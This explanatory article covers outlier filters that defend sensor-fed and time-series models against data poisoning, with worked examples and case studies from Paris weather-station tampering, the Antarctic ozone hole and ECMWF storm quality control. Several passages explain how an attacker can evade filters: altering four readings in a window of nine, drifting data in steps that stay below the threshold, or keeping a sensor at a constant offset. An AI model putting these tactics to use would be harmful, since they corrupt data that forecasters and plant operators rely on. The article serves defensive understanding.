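# Outlier filters against data poisoning in time-series and sensor-fed models, and when they cannot tell attacks from real events

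## How sensor data reaches a model and how outlier filters screen it

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. Models that learn from time series (readings in order of time, usually from sensors) can, for example, forecast electricity demand and air pollution or detect when a water plant is running abnormally. Their training data comes from instruments on rooftops, in fields and in pump rooms, and anyone who can reach an instrument, or the cables and databases behind it, can change what the model learns.

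The usual defence is an outlier filter, a rule that scores how unusual each reading is and acts when the score passes a threshold. *Dive into Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Boniol, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the question of whether to accept or reject extreme observations to a 1777 work by Bernoulli. For most of the time since then, nobody was choosing the outliers on purpose, but an attacker does, and can make them look ordinary. A filter that throws out readings for being extreme can also throw out accurate readings of real events such as heat waves and storms.

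### From the thermometer to the forecast

A thermometer at a weather station might report every ten minutes. Its circuit turns a voltage into a number, and a cable or radio link carries the number to a database, which stores it until someone exports the series to train a model. An attacker can interfere anywhere along this path. They might warm the thermometer itself, as in the suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris in April 2026, change the number on the link, or edit the database months later.

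Engineers call the industrial version of this database a historian. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists other sources that may feed a training set besides historian exports, including archived sensor traces, alarm logs, operators' annotations and automatic cleaning scripts. An intruder can corrupt any of these without touching the running plant. A clerical error can also corrupt them, for instance when someone misaligns the time stamps and files an hour of attack data under normal operation.

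Before training, software cuts the stored series into windows. Each window pairs a stretch of history with the readings that followed it, and the model learns to predict those later readings from the history. Each window starts one step after the previous one, so the windows overlap heavily. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a history of L steps and a forecast of H steps, an altered run of k readings enters L + H + k − 1 windows. With twelve steps of each, a single altered reading enters 24 windows, twelve times as history and twelve times as a reading to be predicted. A run of twelve altered readings enters 35. The contamination rate, meaning the share of the data that is poisoned, therefore depends on whether one counts readings or windows, and a small share of readings can amount to a much larger share of windows.

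The trained model then takes in live readings, which can also be false. False data injection means altering the readings that a running model or estimator uses, whether or not it also learns from them. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) represents the reported value as the true measurement plus a term b, which is zero when nobody is attacking that sensor. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by stage. A poisoner inserts or modifies training samples, while an attacker at the deployment stage targets an already trained model.

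Research often covers only one stage. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025), for example, develops ways to discard attacked readings and keep the rest, but assumes clean training data and leaves attacks on that data to future work. In practice the stages overlap, because live readings are stored in the database and may later become training data. An attacker needs access at both stages to use a backdoor, a planted association that makes a model give the attacker's output whenever a chosen pattern appears.

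### Four causes of one number

Suppose the thermometer reports 22.0°C between readings of about 14.5°C. Someone may have edited the database to corrupt the next model trained on it, or changed the live signal to make only tonight's forecast wrong. The battery may be running low. Or a gust of warm, dry air may have crossed the station, in which case the reading records a genuine rare event, meaning a true but unusual state of the world. All four explanations produce the same number and differ in how it got into the database.

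Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, in *Sensor Faults*, searched records from real deployments for sudden spikes, bursts of noise and values stuck at a constant. They and earlier researchers traced such faults to short circuits, low batteries and, in one lake, a faulty converter board that made a sensor report four to five times the true chlorophyll concentration. Faults affected less than 0.01% of the samples in a six-month data set and close to 20% in a three-month one. The chance that a strange reading comes from a broken sensor therefore varies enormously between networks, and a designer cannot safely borrow the figure from another network. Calibration errors are even harder to find, because a thermometer that reads two degrees too high all year (an offset), or whose calibration slowly changes (sensor drift), still shows the expected pattern of warm afternoons and cold nights.

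How long an anomaly lasts helps a little in telling a real event from a sensor fault. In *Outlier Detection Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks*, Zhang, Meratnia and Havinga (2010) expect a real event, such as a forest fire or a chemical spill, to last for some time and to change the pattern of the data. But faulty sensors also produce long abnormal runs, and Zhang et al. conclude that one sensor's series is hardly enough to tell the two apart. They add that traditional techniques often treat every outlier as an error and so lose the information about events.

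### Three shapes of outlier

Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, distinguish point, contextual and collective outliers. A year of temperatures from one station in a temperate climate can illustrate all three. A reading of 60°C is a point outlier because it is far from every other reading. A reading of 2°C is ordinary in January but a contextual outlier at noon in July. A collective outlier is a run of readings that are unremarkable individually but unusual together, such as a temperature that stays at 18°C for two days and nights, with no afternoon peak and no cooling before dawn. A stuck sensor or an attacker repeating one value would produce such a run, and two days of thick cloud might come close.

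The distinction matters for defence because a filter detects only the patterns it is designed to detect. A rule that compares each reading with the few before and after it will catch the 60°C reading but miss the flat run, because the readings in a flat run don't differ from their neighbours.

### Residuals, thresholds and two ways to be wrong

An outlier filter compares each reading with an expected value, which may come from a forecast of the same series, from other sensors, or from the median of neighbouring readings. The difference between the reading and the expected value is called the residual. The filter usually divides the residual by a measure of normal spread to get a score, then compares the score with a threshold.

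An outlier filter can miss an attack, when an altered reading scores below the threshold, or raise a false flag, when it treats a genuine reading as suspect. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false flags, which occur even in well-behaved data. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, calculate that a single draw from a normal distribution has a 0.135% chance of falling at least three standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 100 draws has a 12.6% chance. A station that reports every ten minutes makes 144 readings a day. If these readings were independent, which they are not quite, at least one genuine reading would be that high on about 18% of days.

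*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* points out that a designer can estimate the false-alarm probability by running the detector on attack-free data, but that the missed-detection probability is harder to estimate because representative attack data is scarce. If the attack-free data comes from a calm year, the designer learns how often the filter flags calm weather but not how it will behave in a storm.

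### A filter worked through

The rolling median filter is among the simplest filters that work well, and it shows most of the difficulties. It takes a short run of readings, finds their median m, and then finds the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances |x − m|. The score of a reading x is

score = |x − m| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD match the standard deviation when the data is normally distributed. A common threshold is 3, but Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest 3.5.

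Suppose a window contains nine readings in °C: 14.1, 14.3, 14.2, 14.5, 22.0, 14.6, 14.4, 14.7 and 14.8. Their median is 14.5. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 7.5, so the median distance, or MAD, is 0.2. Each reading's score is its distance divided by 0.297, which is 1.4826 times the MAD. The spike's score is 25.3, so the filter flags it. The next highest score is 1.3, for the 14.1 reading. The filter then moves the window forward one reading and repeats the calculation.

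A limit of three standard deviations from the mean would have missed the spike. The spike raises the mean to 15.3 and the standard deviation to 2.5, so it lies only 2.66 standard deviations from the mean. Even a larger spike would stay within the limit, because among n readings none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.67 for nine readings. *The Hampel identifier* (2021), an article from the statistics-software company SAS, shows the same failure on a sine curve with four values set far too high. A moving mean with limits at three standard deviations, in windows of seven, misses all four, while the rolling median and MAD catch them.

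If more than half the readings in a median filter's window are identical, as happens easily with a thermometer that records whole degrees, the MAD is zero and any reading that differs from the median, however slightly, gets an infinite score. Designers have to set a minimum value for the MAD or accept many false flags.

### Masking and swamping

Masking occurs when outliers hide one another. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate it with ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two at 8.2 and 8.3. When scored with the mean and standard deviation, the two large values get 1.87 and 1.91, because each inflates the standard deviation used to score the other. When scored with the median and MAD, they get about 26.

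The median filter resists false readings up to a point. The median has a breakdown point of nearly 50%, so an attacker must replace about half the readings before the estimate can move without limit. In a window of nine, four false readings cannot move it that way, but they can still shift it a little, which is enough for a patient attacker. The table lists the score of every reading in the window to show this effect.

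| Window of nine readings (°C) | Median | MAD | Outcome at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered: 14.1, 14.3, 14.2, 14.5, **17.6**, 14.6, 14.4, 14.7, 14.8 | 14.5 | 0.2 | The false 17.6 scores 10.5; flagged |
| Four altered: 14.1, 14.3, 14.2, **17.5, 17.6, 17.4, 17.7**, 14.7, 14.8 | 14.8 | 0.7 | Highest score 2.8; nothing flagged |
| Five altered: 14.1, 14.3, 14.2, **17.5, 17.6, 17.4, 17.7, 17.5**, 14.8 | 17.4 | 0.3 | The four true readings score 5.8 to 7.4; all flagged |
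| None altered, cold front: 21.3, 21.1, 21.2, 21.4, 21.0, 21.2, 14.2, 14.0, 13.9 | 21.1 | 0.2 | The last three score 23.3 to 24.3; all flagged |

A single reading of 17.6 is clearly an outlier. Four in a row raise the median to the highest true reading and more than triple the MAD, so all four pass the filter. With a fifth, most of the readings are false, and the filter flags the true ones instead.

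That last effect is called swamping. Outliers distort the standard used to judge readings, so good readings look bad. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a milder example with eleven measurements of gear strength, in which a single low outlier of 1958 causes a test for two outliers to also flag an ordinary reading of 2185.

The cold front in the table also causes good readings to be flagged, although none of the readings is false. (Strictly, swamping is caused by outliers, whereas here the older good readings cause the newer ones to be flagged.) The temperature really fell by seven degrees, but a live filter can compare new readings only with past ones, so it flags the colder readings as errors. If the next two readings are 14.1 and 13.8, five of the latest nine readings are cold, so the median drops to 14.2 and the newest reading passes with a score of 0.7. A filter working on stored data can put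 the reading in the middle of its window and use later readings as well. It then passes a clean, lasting step, but it still flags a large real excursion that lasts only one to four readings.

### Drop, down-weight or repair

A filter can replace, drop or down-weight a reading it flags. The repairing version of the rolling median filter keeps a reading if its distance from the median is within the threshold and otherwise replaces it with the median (Pearson, 2016), so the spike of 22.0 becomes 14.5. Down-weighting keeps the reading but reduces its influence. One scheme that Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe, the biweight, sets u = (x − m)/(9 × MAD) and gives the reading a weight of (1 − u²)², or zero once |u| exceeds 1. Dropping and down-weighting give different results near the threshold. If the middle reading had been 15.5 instead of 22.0, its score would have been 3.4, so a filter that drops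 at 3 would discard it, while the biweight would give it a weight of 48%. The biweight gives the 22.0 a weight of zero, which has the same effect as dropping it.

If the reading was false, all of this is to the good. If it was true, each response loses something different:

- Dropping leaves a gap. With the twelve-step windows described earlier, one missing reading spoils 24 training windows, and if the record holds only one great storm, the model may never see a storm at all.
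- Down-weighting keeps the storm in the record but teaches the model that it matters less than an ordinary afternoon, and does so most strongly for the most extreme readings.
- Repair leaves a record with no gap, in which the storm never happened. This is arguably the worst loss, because the model learns that the conditions before the storm led to ordinary weather, and a later user of the data may not know that anything is missing.

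Statisticians have long been wary of automatic rejection. The standards body ASTM, in its *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations*, recommends keeping an outlier that is merely an extreme case of normal variability and treating it like any other observation. If the outlier may instead come from an error, ASTM recommends an investigation, which may or may not end in rejection. Iglewicz and Hoaglin go further and advise analysts to use outliers whose causes they have not clearly determined, even when these appear to be in error. That is sound advice for a factory, where errors do not adapt to the inspector, but it would help a poisoner, who supplies readings of undetermined cause.

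### When normal itself changes

Everything so far assumes that normal behavior stays the same, but it often changes. Concept drift is a genuine, lasting change in the process being measured, which makes an old model out of date. If a city paves the field around the weather station, nights there get warmer, and a model trained on earlier nights will be wrong from then on. The remedy is retraining, or fitting the model again on newer data. Ozbek and colleagues note that many industrial operators periodically rebuild or refresh their models from historian logs. The filter needs retraining too, because the old data also determined which residuals it treats as normal.

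Retraining gives an attacker another way to corrupt the model. Chandola and colleagues list, among the field's basic difficulties, that normal behaviour keeps evolving and that adversaries adapt to make their observations appear normal. The attacker in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) may lie dormant before injecting a disturbance that gradually degrades the system. A filter has to update to stop flagging the warmer nights, but then it will also accept gradual poisoning, in which an attacker moves the data in steps that each stay below the threshold until the model takes as normal what it would once have rejected.

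## The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, April 2026

The suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle airport was abrupt. The airport's weather station reported a jump of 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and one of 5°C on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), and each jump set the day's highest temperature at the site. On 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before rising to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The 4°C rise on 6 April also took 12 minutes, according to Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (2026). The readings then dropped back quickly.

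News accounts disagree on some details. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim put both peaks at 22°C in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, while Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* reports 21°C at 7 p.m. on one date and 22°C at 9:30 p.m. on the other. These differences don't affect the main point that a single station twice reported its warmest air of the day in the evening.

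### The bets and the complaint

The daily high mattered because Polymarket, a prediction market, used readings from this one station to settle bets on the highest temperature in Paris. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature contract that month, Insurance Journal reports. On 15 April one trader staked $119 against a high of 18°C and made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that this was 20 times the trader's typical stake. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes an account less than 30 days old that turned $735 into nearly $14,000 on the 6 April contract.

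Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed both spikes and alerted Météo-France, the national weather service, which runs the station. Météo-France technicians examined the sensor data and inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that it was acting on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of sensor data. It has not described these physical findings, and its spokesperson declined to answer further questions from Insurance Journal.

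The well-known hair dryer story is speculation by users of weather and betting forums, who also suggested a lighter. Travel Extra's headline attributes the hair dryer claim to Météo-France, but the article gives only the two grounds in the complaint. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that a portable heat source held near the sensor housing for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees. That makes the method feasible, but it isn't evidence that anyone used it. The complaint's wording doesn't identify the method either, since interfering with a data processing system could mean heating its sensor or breaking into its software.

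The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime. In mid-July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, still wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked" and mentioned no arrest or charge (*Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). Public evidence strongly suggests that the readings did not represent the air around Paris, but it has not been proven who caused them or how.

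### Four automatic checks

Weather services commonly screen station readings with four simple checks. Each is an outlier filter, and each uses a different definition of an expected reading.

A range check compares a reading with fixed limits. *BRUCE (Bayesian Rio Urban Climate Estimator)* (2026), a model that estimates air temperatures across Rio de Janeiro from a mixed network of stations, keeps daily medians and maxima only if they lie between 7°C and 45°C. Limits can also vary by season and site. Météo-France's climate summary for the airport station, the *Fiche climatologique*, gives an average April high of 15.8°C and an April record of 28.6°C, set in 2018. A reading of 21.9°C is warm for the month but well below the record, so it passes. Flagging it would require tight, separate limits for each hour of the day.

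A step check limits how far the temperature may move between one reading and the next, so its result depends heavily on the interval between readings. The 15 April rise averaged about 0.4°C a minute, so a limit of 3°C between one-minute readings would let it through unless more than half the rise came within a single minute. The same rise averages 4.2°C over ten minutes, so a limit of 3°C per ten minutes would flag it. With hourly readings, the whole spike might fall between two of them, and the check would then miss it even though the station's separately stored daily maximum would still include it.

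A persistence check tests for the reverse fault, a sensor whose readings change too little. It might require the temperature to vary by at least 0.1°C in an hour. This catches a stuck thermometer, such as one that reports 18°C for two days, but a spike passes because it adds variation.

A neighbour check uses nearby stations to estimate what a station should report, adjusts for the usual difference between sites, and scores the residual, which is the gap between the estimate and the actual reading. This is the check the Paris readings clearly fail. Hallali described the jump as "absent from every neighbouring observation", and Bubblemaps found no other station in the area that recorded it. If the surrounding stations stayed on their evening cooling curve on 15 April, the residual at the peak was about 5°C.

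A residual of 5°C is more convincing when neighbouring stations normally agree closely, and some agree surprisingly poorly. *BRUCE (Bayesian Rio Urban Climate Estimator)* includes an official station and a citizen's station about 248 metres apart. Over 83 days, their daily median temperatures differed by 1.2°C on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0°C, although their daily maxima agreed almost exactly on average. A neighbour check on those medians with a threshold of three standard deviations would accept any gap from −1.8°C to 4.2°C, so an attacker could move one station's median by almost 3°C on a typical day without a flag. A designer also cannot apply one standard correction to all airports. The Rio researchers suspected that paved runways made airport stations read warm, but found biases in opposite directions at different airports.

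Whether a filter catches the spike also depends on which statistic it compares. A half-hour spike covers 2% of a day, so it would hardly move the daily median, but it can determine the daily maximum. The Paris residual shrinks when daily maxima are compared, because the false peak of 21.9°C is then only 3.1°C above the true afternoon high of 18.8°C, which replaces the 16.9°C just before the jump as the baseline. If daily maxima at neighbouring stations scattered by 1.0°C, as the Rio medians did, the spike would score 3.1, barely over a threshold of 3.

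### The same checks on real jumps

Real temperature jumps can be larger than the ones in Paris and just as fast. At about one in the morning on 9 June 2011, a heat burst raised the temperature at the airport in Wichita, Kansas, from 29°C to 39°C in 20 minutes. In a heat burst, rain from a dying thunderstorm evaporates in the dry air below and cools it, which makes the air sink. Once all the rain has evaporated, the air warms by almost 10°C for every further kilometre it sinks. If it has enough momentum to reach the ground, it arrives hot, very dry and usually with strong gusts.

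The fastest temperature rise on record occurred in Spearfish, South Dakota, on 22 January 1943. At about 7:30 a.m. the temperature rose from −20°C to 7°C in two minutes, after a chinook, the local name for a foehn (a wind that warms as it descends the lee side of mountains), pushed away a shallow layer of arctic air. It reached 12°C by nine o'clock. Then the wind died, the cold air returned, and the temperature fell back to −20°C in 27 minutes.

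The table shows the results of the four checks for all three events. The limits are illustrative, and the steps for Paris and Wichita are calculated assuming a steady rise.

| Check | Charles de Gaulle, 15 April 2026 | Wichita, 9 June 2011 | Spearfish, 22 January 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range: the site's usual extremes for the month | 21.9°C; pass | 39°C; pass | 7°C; pass |
| Step: 3°C in one minute | About 0.4°C; pass | About 0.5°C; pass | About 14°C; flag |
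| Step: 3°C in ten minutes | About 4.2°C; flag | About 4.7°C; flag | About 27°C; flag |
| Persistence: at least 0.1°C of change in an hour | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Neighbours | About 5°C too warm; flag | Flag if the burst misses the other stations | Flag if the other stations are still in cold air |

With the one-minute limit, the step check accepts the suspected tampering in Paris and rejects the genuine record at Spearfish. Tightening the limit doesn't help. The temperature rose slightly faster in Wichita than in Paris, so any limit on the average rate that flags Paris also flags Wichita.

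A neighbour check can also mistake real weather for a false reading when the event is local. Heat bursts can be small enough to fall between stations, and the edge of a chinook can be very sharp. During the same spell of weather in January 1943, the town of Lead in the Black Hills was at 11°C while Deadwood, about two and a half kilometres away, was at −27°C. Both readings were correct, but each would have looked wrong compared with the other. Checking whether neighbouring stations agree works well for most weather, which usually covers more than one station, but poorly for local events. It works worst where stations are sparse, since a real storm or hot wind is then more likely to reach only one of them.

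Duration separates these particular cases somewhat better. At ten-minute intervals, the warm spell at Spearfish fills nine readings in a row, so the rolling median filter described earlier, with a window of nine centred on the reading being tested, would accept it. A half-hour spike fills only three or four readings, and the filter would flag it. But the filter would also flag short heat bursts that are real, and an attacker who knew the rule could heat the sensor for longer. A live filter would also flag the first warm readings at Spearfish, just as it flagged the cold front.

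Hallali also mentioned that humidity dropped abruptly at about the time of the April 15 spike. That alone fits either explanation, because a heater close to both sensors and a heat burst would each cause a sharp drop. Relative humidity is the water vapour in the air as a share of the most it could hold, and warmer air can hold more. Heating air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without removing any water lowers a relative humidity of 60% to about 44%. The dew point, the temperature at which the air's vapour begins to condense, is more useful for distinguishing the two. It stays the same if someone merely heats the air but normally falls in a heat burst, which brings in drier air from above. The published remarks don't include the size of the humidity drop, so outsiders can't calculate whether the dew point fell in Paris.

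Hallali also told DL News that in 15 years of operational meteorology he had not known weather to behave like this "on its own". He argued partly from timing, because the jumps came within the period that determined the bets. This timing is much of what makes the Paris case persuasive, but thermometer data doesn't include information about the bets. Without the bets and the inspection, the evidence is a brief warm spike at one station, and a small heat burst would look the same in the data.

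A repairing filter that replaced the Paris peak with a value estimated from nearby stations would probably have improved the data. The same repair at Spearfish, using stations still under the arctic air, would have replaced a true reading of 7°C with one near −20°C and erased a world record.

### A won bet and a poisoned model

The suspected purpose of the Paris tampering was to win bets, and nobody has reported that it poisoned a model. The suspect readings could still reach a training set later, through the station's archive. (Weather forecasting systems run further checks of their own before they use a station's readings.)

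The contamination from such spikes would depend on which data the model is trained on. If each of the two spikes altered three readings in a ten-minute series, six of April's 4,320 readings would be false, a contamination rate of 0.14%. In a series of daily highs, two of 30 values would be false, or 6.7%. If the true high on 6 April was 18°C, the two false peaks would raise the month's average high by about 0.24°C. They would barely affect a model trained on many years of data, but might noticeably affect one fitted only to recent weeks.

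A bettor needs a false reading to stand only until the bet settles. Polymarket left the settled contracts final, Mealha reports, so Infoclimat's alerts and the complaint did not undo the payouts. Polymarket only moved future bets to the station at Paris–Le Bourget airport, which is again a single source. A poisoner needs the false reading to stay in the data until training, perhaps months later. By then the weather service may have compared it with other stations and corrected it, so large, conspicuous spikes are a poor choice for poisoning.

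A small, constant offset would suit a poisoner better. Keeping a sensor 1.2°C too warm for months would create a gap like the one between the two neighbouring stations in Rio. A model without station-specific corrections would learn the false warmth as part of the climate. *BRUCE (Bayesian Rio Urban Climate Estimator)* gives each station its own correction term to absorb such persistent differences, which should limit the damage to its temperature estimates as long as most other stations have not been tampered with.

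## Ozone and storm readings that automatic checks distrusted

The spikes at Charles de Gaulle were probably false, and a good filter should have flagged them. In two older and better documented cases, the ozone hole over Antarctica and a pair of storms that hit Europe in December 1999, automatic checks flagged extreme but true readings as suspect. Nobody was tampering with the data in either case, so they give some idea of the harm these checks can do when there is no attack.

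### A limit of 180 Dobson units

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists measure the total amount above a point in Dobson units (DU). At standard temperature and pressure, 100 DU would form a layer of ozone one millimetre thick. When measurements began in Antarctica in the 1950s, spring values were around 300 DU, according to the US weather and ocean agency NOAA.

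From late 1978, NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite carried an instrument called TOMS that made about 50 million ozone measurements a year. TOMS recorded ultraviolet sunlight scattered back by the atmosphere, and software inferred the ozone total using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that these profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (DU). The software could not reliably process data far outside that range, so it flagged them. The threshold for low ozone was 180 DU, and nobody had reported a reliable measurement below it before 1983.

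This was a range check with limits taken from past experience. Such a check works well against transmission errors, but it also flags the first true reading that falls outside anything seen before.

The team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was about nine months behind in processing data, so it did not get to the October 1983 readings until mid-1984 (accounts vary between June, July and August). The team noticed a sudden increase in flags for low ozone. They first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. They then compared the readings with the only Antarctic ground data they had, from the South Pole station. The station had reported about 300 DU, while the satellite showed less than 180.

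The ground data were wrong because the station's observers had used the wrong wavelengths, and the station's scientists later declared the readings impossible to correct. The NASA team didn't know this and held back its findings. Readings from the South Pole for October 1984 then confirmed the satellite's low values, and in December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August.

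In May 1985, before the conference, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that spring ozone over the Halley Bay station had fallen steeply. The monthly average there had dropped from about 300 DU to less than 200 by 1983, according to a University of Reading article. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data confirmed the low values, but his letter went to a group that worked with balloons, and the satellite data for that month were still unprocessed.

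### The popular story and the participants' accounts

Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's ozone processing team, wrote that the software never simply threw data out. Many scientists and textbooks repeated a story that it had discarded the low readings, and that NASA found them only after the British paper appeared. Statisticians told a variant that blamed robust statistical methods, which are designed to resist outliers. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story and eventually wrote to NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) printed the reply, in which McPeters wrote that the myth began when a colleague who was not directly involved gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

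The story is wrong about the timing. McPeters had an obvious interest in defending his team, but the conference abstract is evidence from the time and predates the British paper by about five months. The story does have some basis, since Bhartia and McPeters themselves describe a "large rejection of data over Antarctica" when the software first processed the readings. To recover usable values, the team had to extrapolate the standard profiles below 200 DU.

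Joseph Farman, the lead author of the British paper, was more critical. In an interview quoted by a commenter on the blog RealClimate, he said that the software had flagged around 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking at the flags, though he added, "at least they didn't delete it". His claim that nobody was looking conflicts with NASA's account. In the RealClimate post itself, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt judged the story mostly true and blamed the delay mainly on poor communication between research groups.

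Farman's last remark matters most for filter design. The flagged measurements were still on file, so the team could process them again with better profiles and map the hole. Deleting them would have left the remaining data biased as well as incomplete. Suppose five readings from one region are 150, 165, 175, 185 and 195 DU. Their mean is 174, but if a filter deletes everything below 180, the mean of the remaining two is 190. Replacing the low values with the trusted ground reading could have been worse still, because the record would then have shown a normal Antarctic spring.

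Keeping flagged data also lets analysts count and map the flags. A single low value among 50 million measurements is most likely an error, but thousands in the same region and month need an explanation, and someone has to look for it. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting in 1978 where the software had failed on data from an earlier satellite. The failures due to implausibly low ozone were mostly over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed his plot for most of an hour but left the matter unresolved.

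The team was right to check the readings against a second source, but they had only one such source and it was wrong, which delayed them by several months. An attacker could also get true readings rejected by tampering with the reference station, without touching the satellite.

### Merging observations with a forecast

NASA's scientists could spend months checking flagged readings, but a weather service has only hours, so its software has to weight each reading automatically.

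Weather models need a complete picture of the present atmosphere to start from, and observations cover it only in patches. Forecasters therefore begin with a background, which is a short forecast made from the previous picture, and adjust it towards the new observations. The result is called the analysis, and the process is called data assimilation. For a single quantity with a background value b and an observed value o, the calculation is

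analysis = b + w(o − b), where w = σb² / (σb² + σo²).

Here σb and σo are the typical errors (standard deviations) of the background and the observation. If the background pressure is 980 hPa, a station reports 970, and the two errors are equal, then w is one half and the analysis is 975. Holm (2014) points out in *Variational Quality Control* that w does not depend on the observed value when errors follow a normal distribution. A station that mistakenly sent 870 hPa would therefore pull the analysis down to an absurd 925.

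To prevent this, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) first applies a background check, which rejects an observation if its residual, o − b, exceeds a set multiple of the standard deviation expected from both errors together. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) gives the old multiple as about five and the resulting limit for surface pressure as about 4 hPa, although *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) had given that limit as about 6 hPa.

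A gap that large usually means a bad reading. But near the centre of a violent storm, the background forecast can easily be off by more than 4 hPa, and the residual alone can't show whether the forecast or the barometer is wrong.

From 1996 to 2009, readings that passed this check met a second filter inside the assimilation itself, known as variational quality control. It assumed that a small share of readings were gross errors, equally likely to take any value. With d as the residual in standard deviations, the weight of a reading under that assumption is

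e^(−d²/2) / (e^(−d²/2) + γ),

where γ depends on how common gross errors are. If γ is 0.01, for illustration, the weight is 98% at one standard deviation, 53% at three and 0.04% at five. The filter in effect trusted a reading or ignored it, with a narrow band of doubt between.

### Lothar and Martin

Two small, intense storms crossed western Europe within two days of each other in December 1999. Dense networks of good barometers in France and Germany recorded both storms well. But when Tavolato and Isaksen examined ERA-Interim, they found that ECMWF's software had rejected many of the most important readings. ERA-Interim is a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by running one version of the assimilation software over decades of stored observations, and it used the old checks.

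Lothar arrived first, on 26 December. The lowest pressure observed at 6:00 UTC was 962.4 hPa, but the background check rejected the lowest readings, and the storm's pressure in the reanalysis fell only to 978.0 hPa. When Martin followed the next evening, the check rejected most of the pressure readings near the centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa. The reanalysis showed the storm too weak and too far east. A meteorologist's hand analysis showed that all the French observations were correct.

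The French stations' readings also agreed with one another. A neighbour check like the one that exposed the Paris thermometer would have counted this in their favour, but the background check did not take it into account because it compared each station separately with the same wrong forecast.

Such rejections matter for machine learning because many AI weather models train on reanalyses, as *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) notes. If quality control weakens a storm in the reanalysis, the storm is also weaker in the training data.

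### The Huber norm

On 8 September 2009 ECMWF adopted a gentler rule for pressure, wind and temperature readings from ground stations, ships, buoys, aircraft and balloons. It is based on the Huber norm, named after the statistician Peter Huber. Assimilation software looks for the analysis with the lowest total cost, where each reading adds a cost that grows with its distance d from the analysis. Under the Huber norm the cost is

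- d²/2 if |d| is at most δ, and
- δ|d| − δ²/2 if |d| is greater than δ.

The Huber norm applies a quadratic penalty to small departures and a linear one to large departures. A reading influences the analysis in proportion to the slope of its penalty curve. With a purely quadratic penalty, the slope is the departure d, so a reading that is twice as far off has twice the influence. With the Huber norm, the slope stops growing when the departure reaches δ, so a reading beyond that point gets δ/|d| of the weight it would have under the quadratic penalty.

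The old background check would normally have rejected a reading ten standard deviations off, and if the reading had passed, the second filter would have given it a weight of about 10⁻²⁰. Under the Huber norm with δ = 1, its weight is 10%, or 19% by Tavolato and Isaksen's definition, which uses the ratio of the cost functions instead of their slopes. In practice, ECMWF fits δ separately to each type of observation.

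The case for the change rested on 18 months of residuals from 2006 and 2007. Large residuals became steadily rarer as their size increased, whereas those of every size should have been about equally common if outliers were mostly gross errors. After excluding stations known to be unreliable, Tavolato and Isaksen found few exceptions to this pattern. One was a group of Chinese aircraft that for three months reported temperatures above freezing with a minus sign. Tavolato and Isaksen concluded that most outliers carry some real information about the weather. This is good evidence about instruments that nobody is attacking, but it doesn't show that readings chosen by an attacker would be informative too.

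Because a single outlying reading could no longer do much damage, ECMWF also relaxed the background check from about five standard deviations to about 15. The check still catches nonsense such as a temperature of absolute zero. In a comparison covering six weeks of late 2008, the relaxed check rejected 0.19% of pressure readings from land stations (about 10,000), down from 0.58% (about 31,000).

Agreement between readings now affects the analysis too. The table shows how far the analysis moves when several readings all lie ten units below the background. These figures are for independent errors, each with a standard deviation of one unit, and δ = 1.

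| Agreeing readings, each 10 units below the background | Old checks | Huber norm | No quality control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

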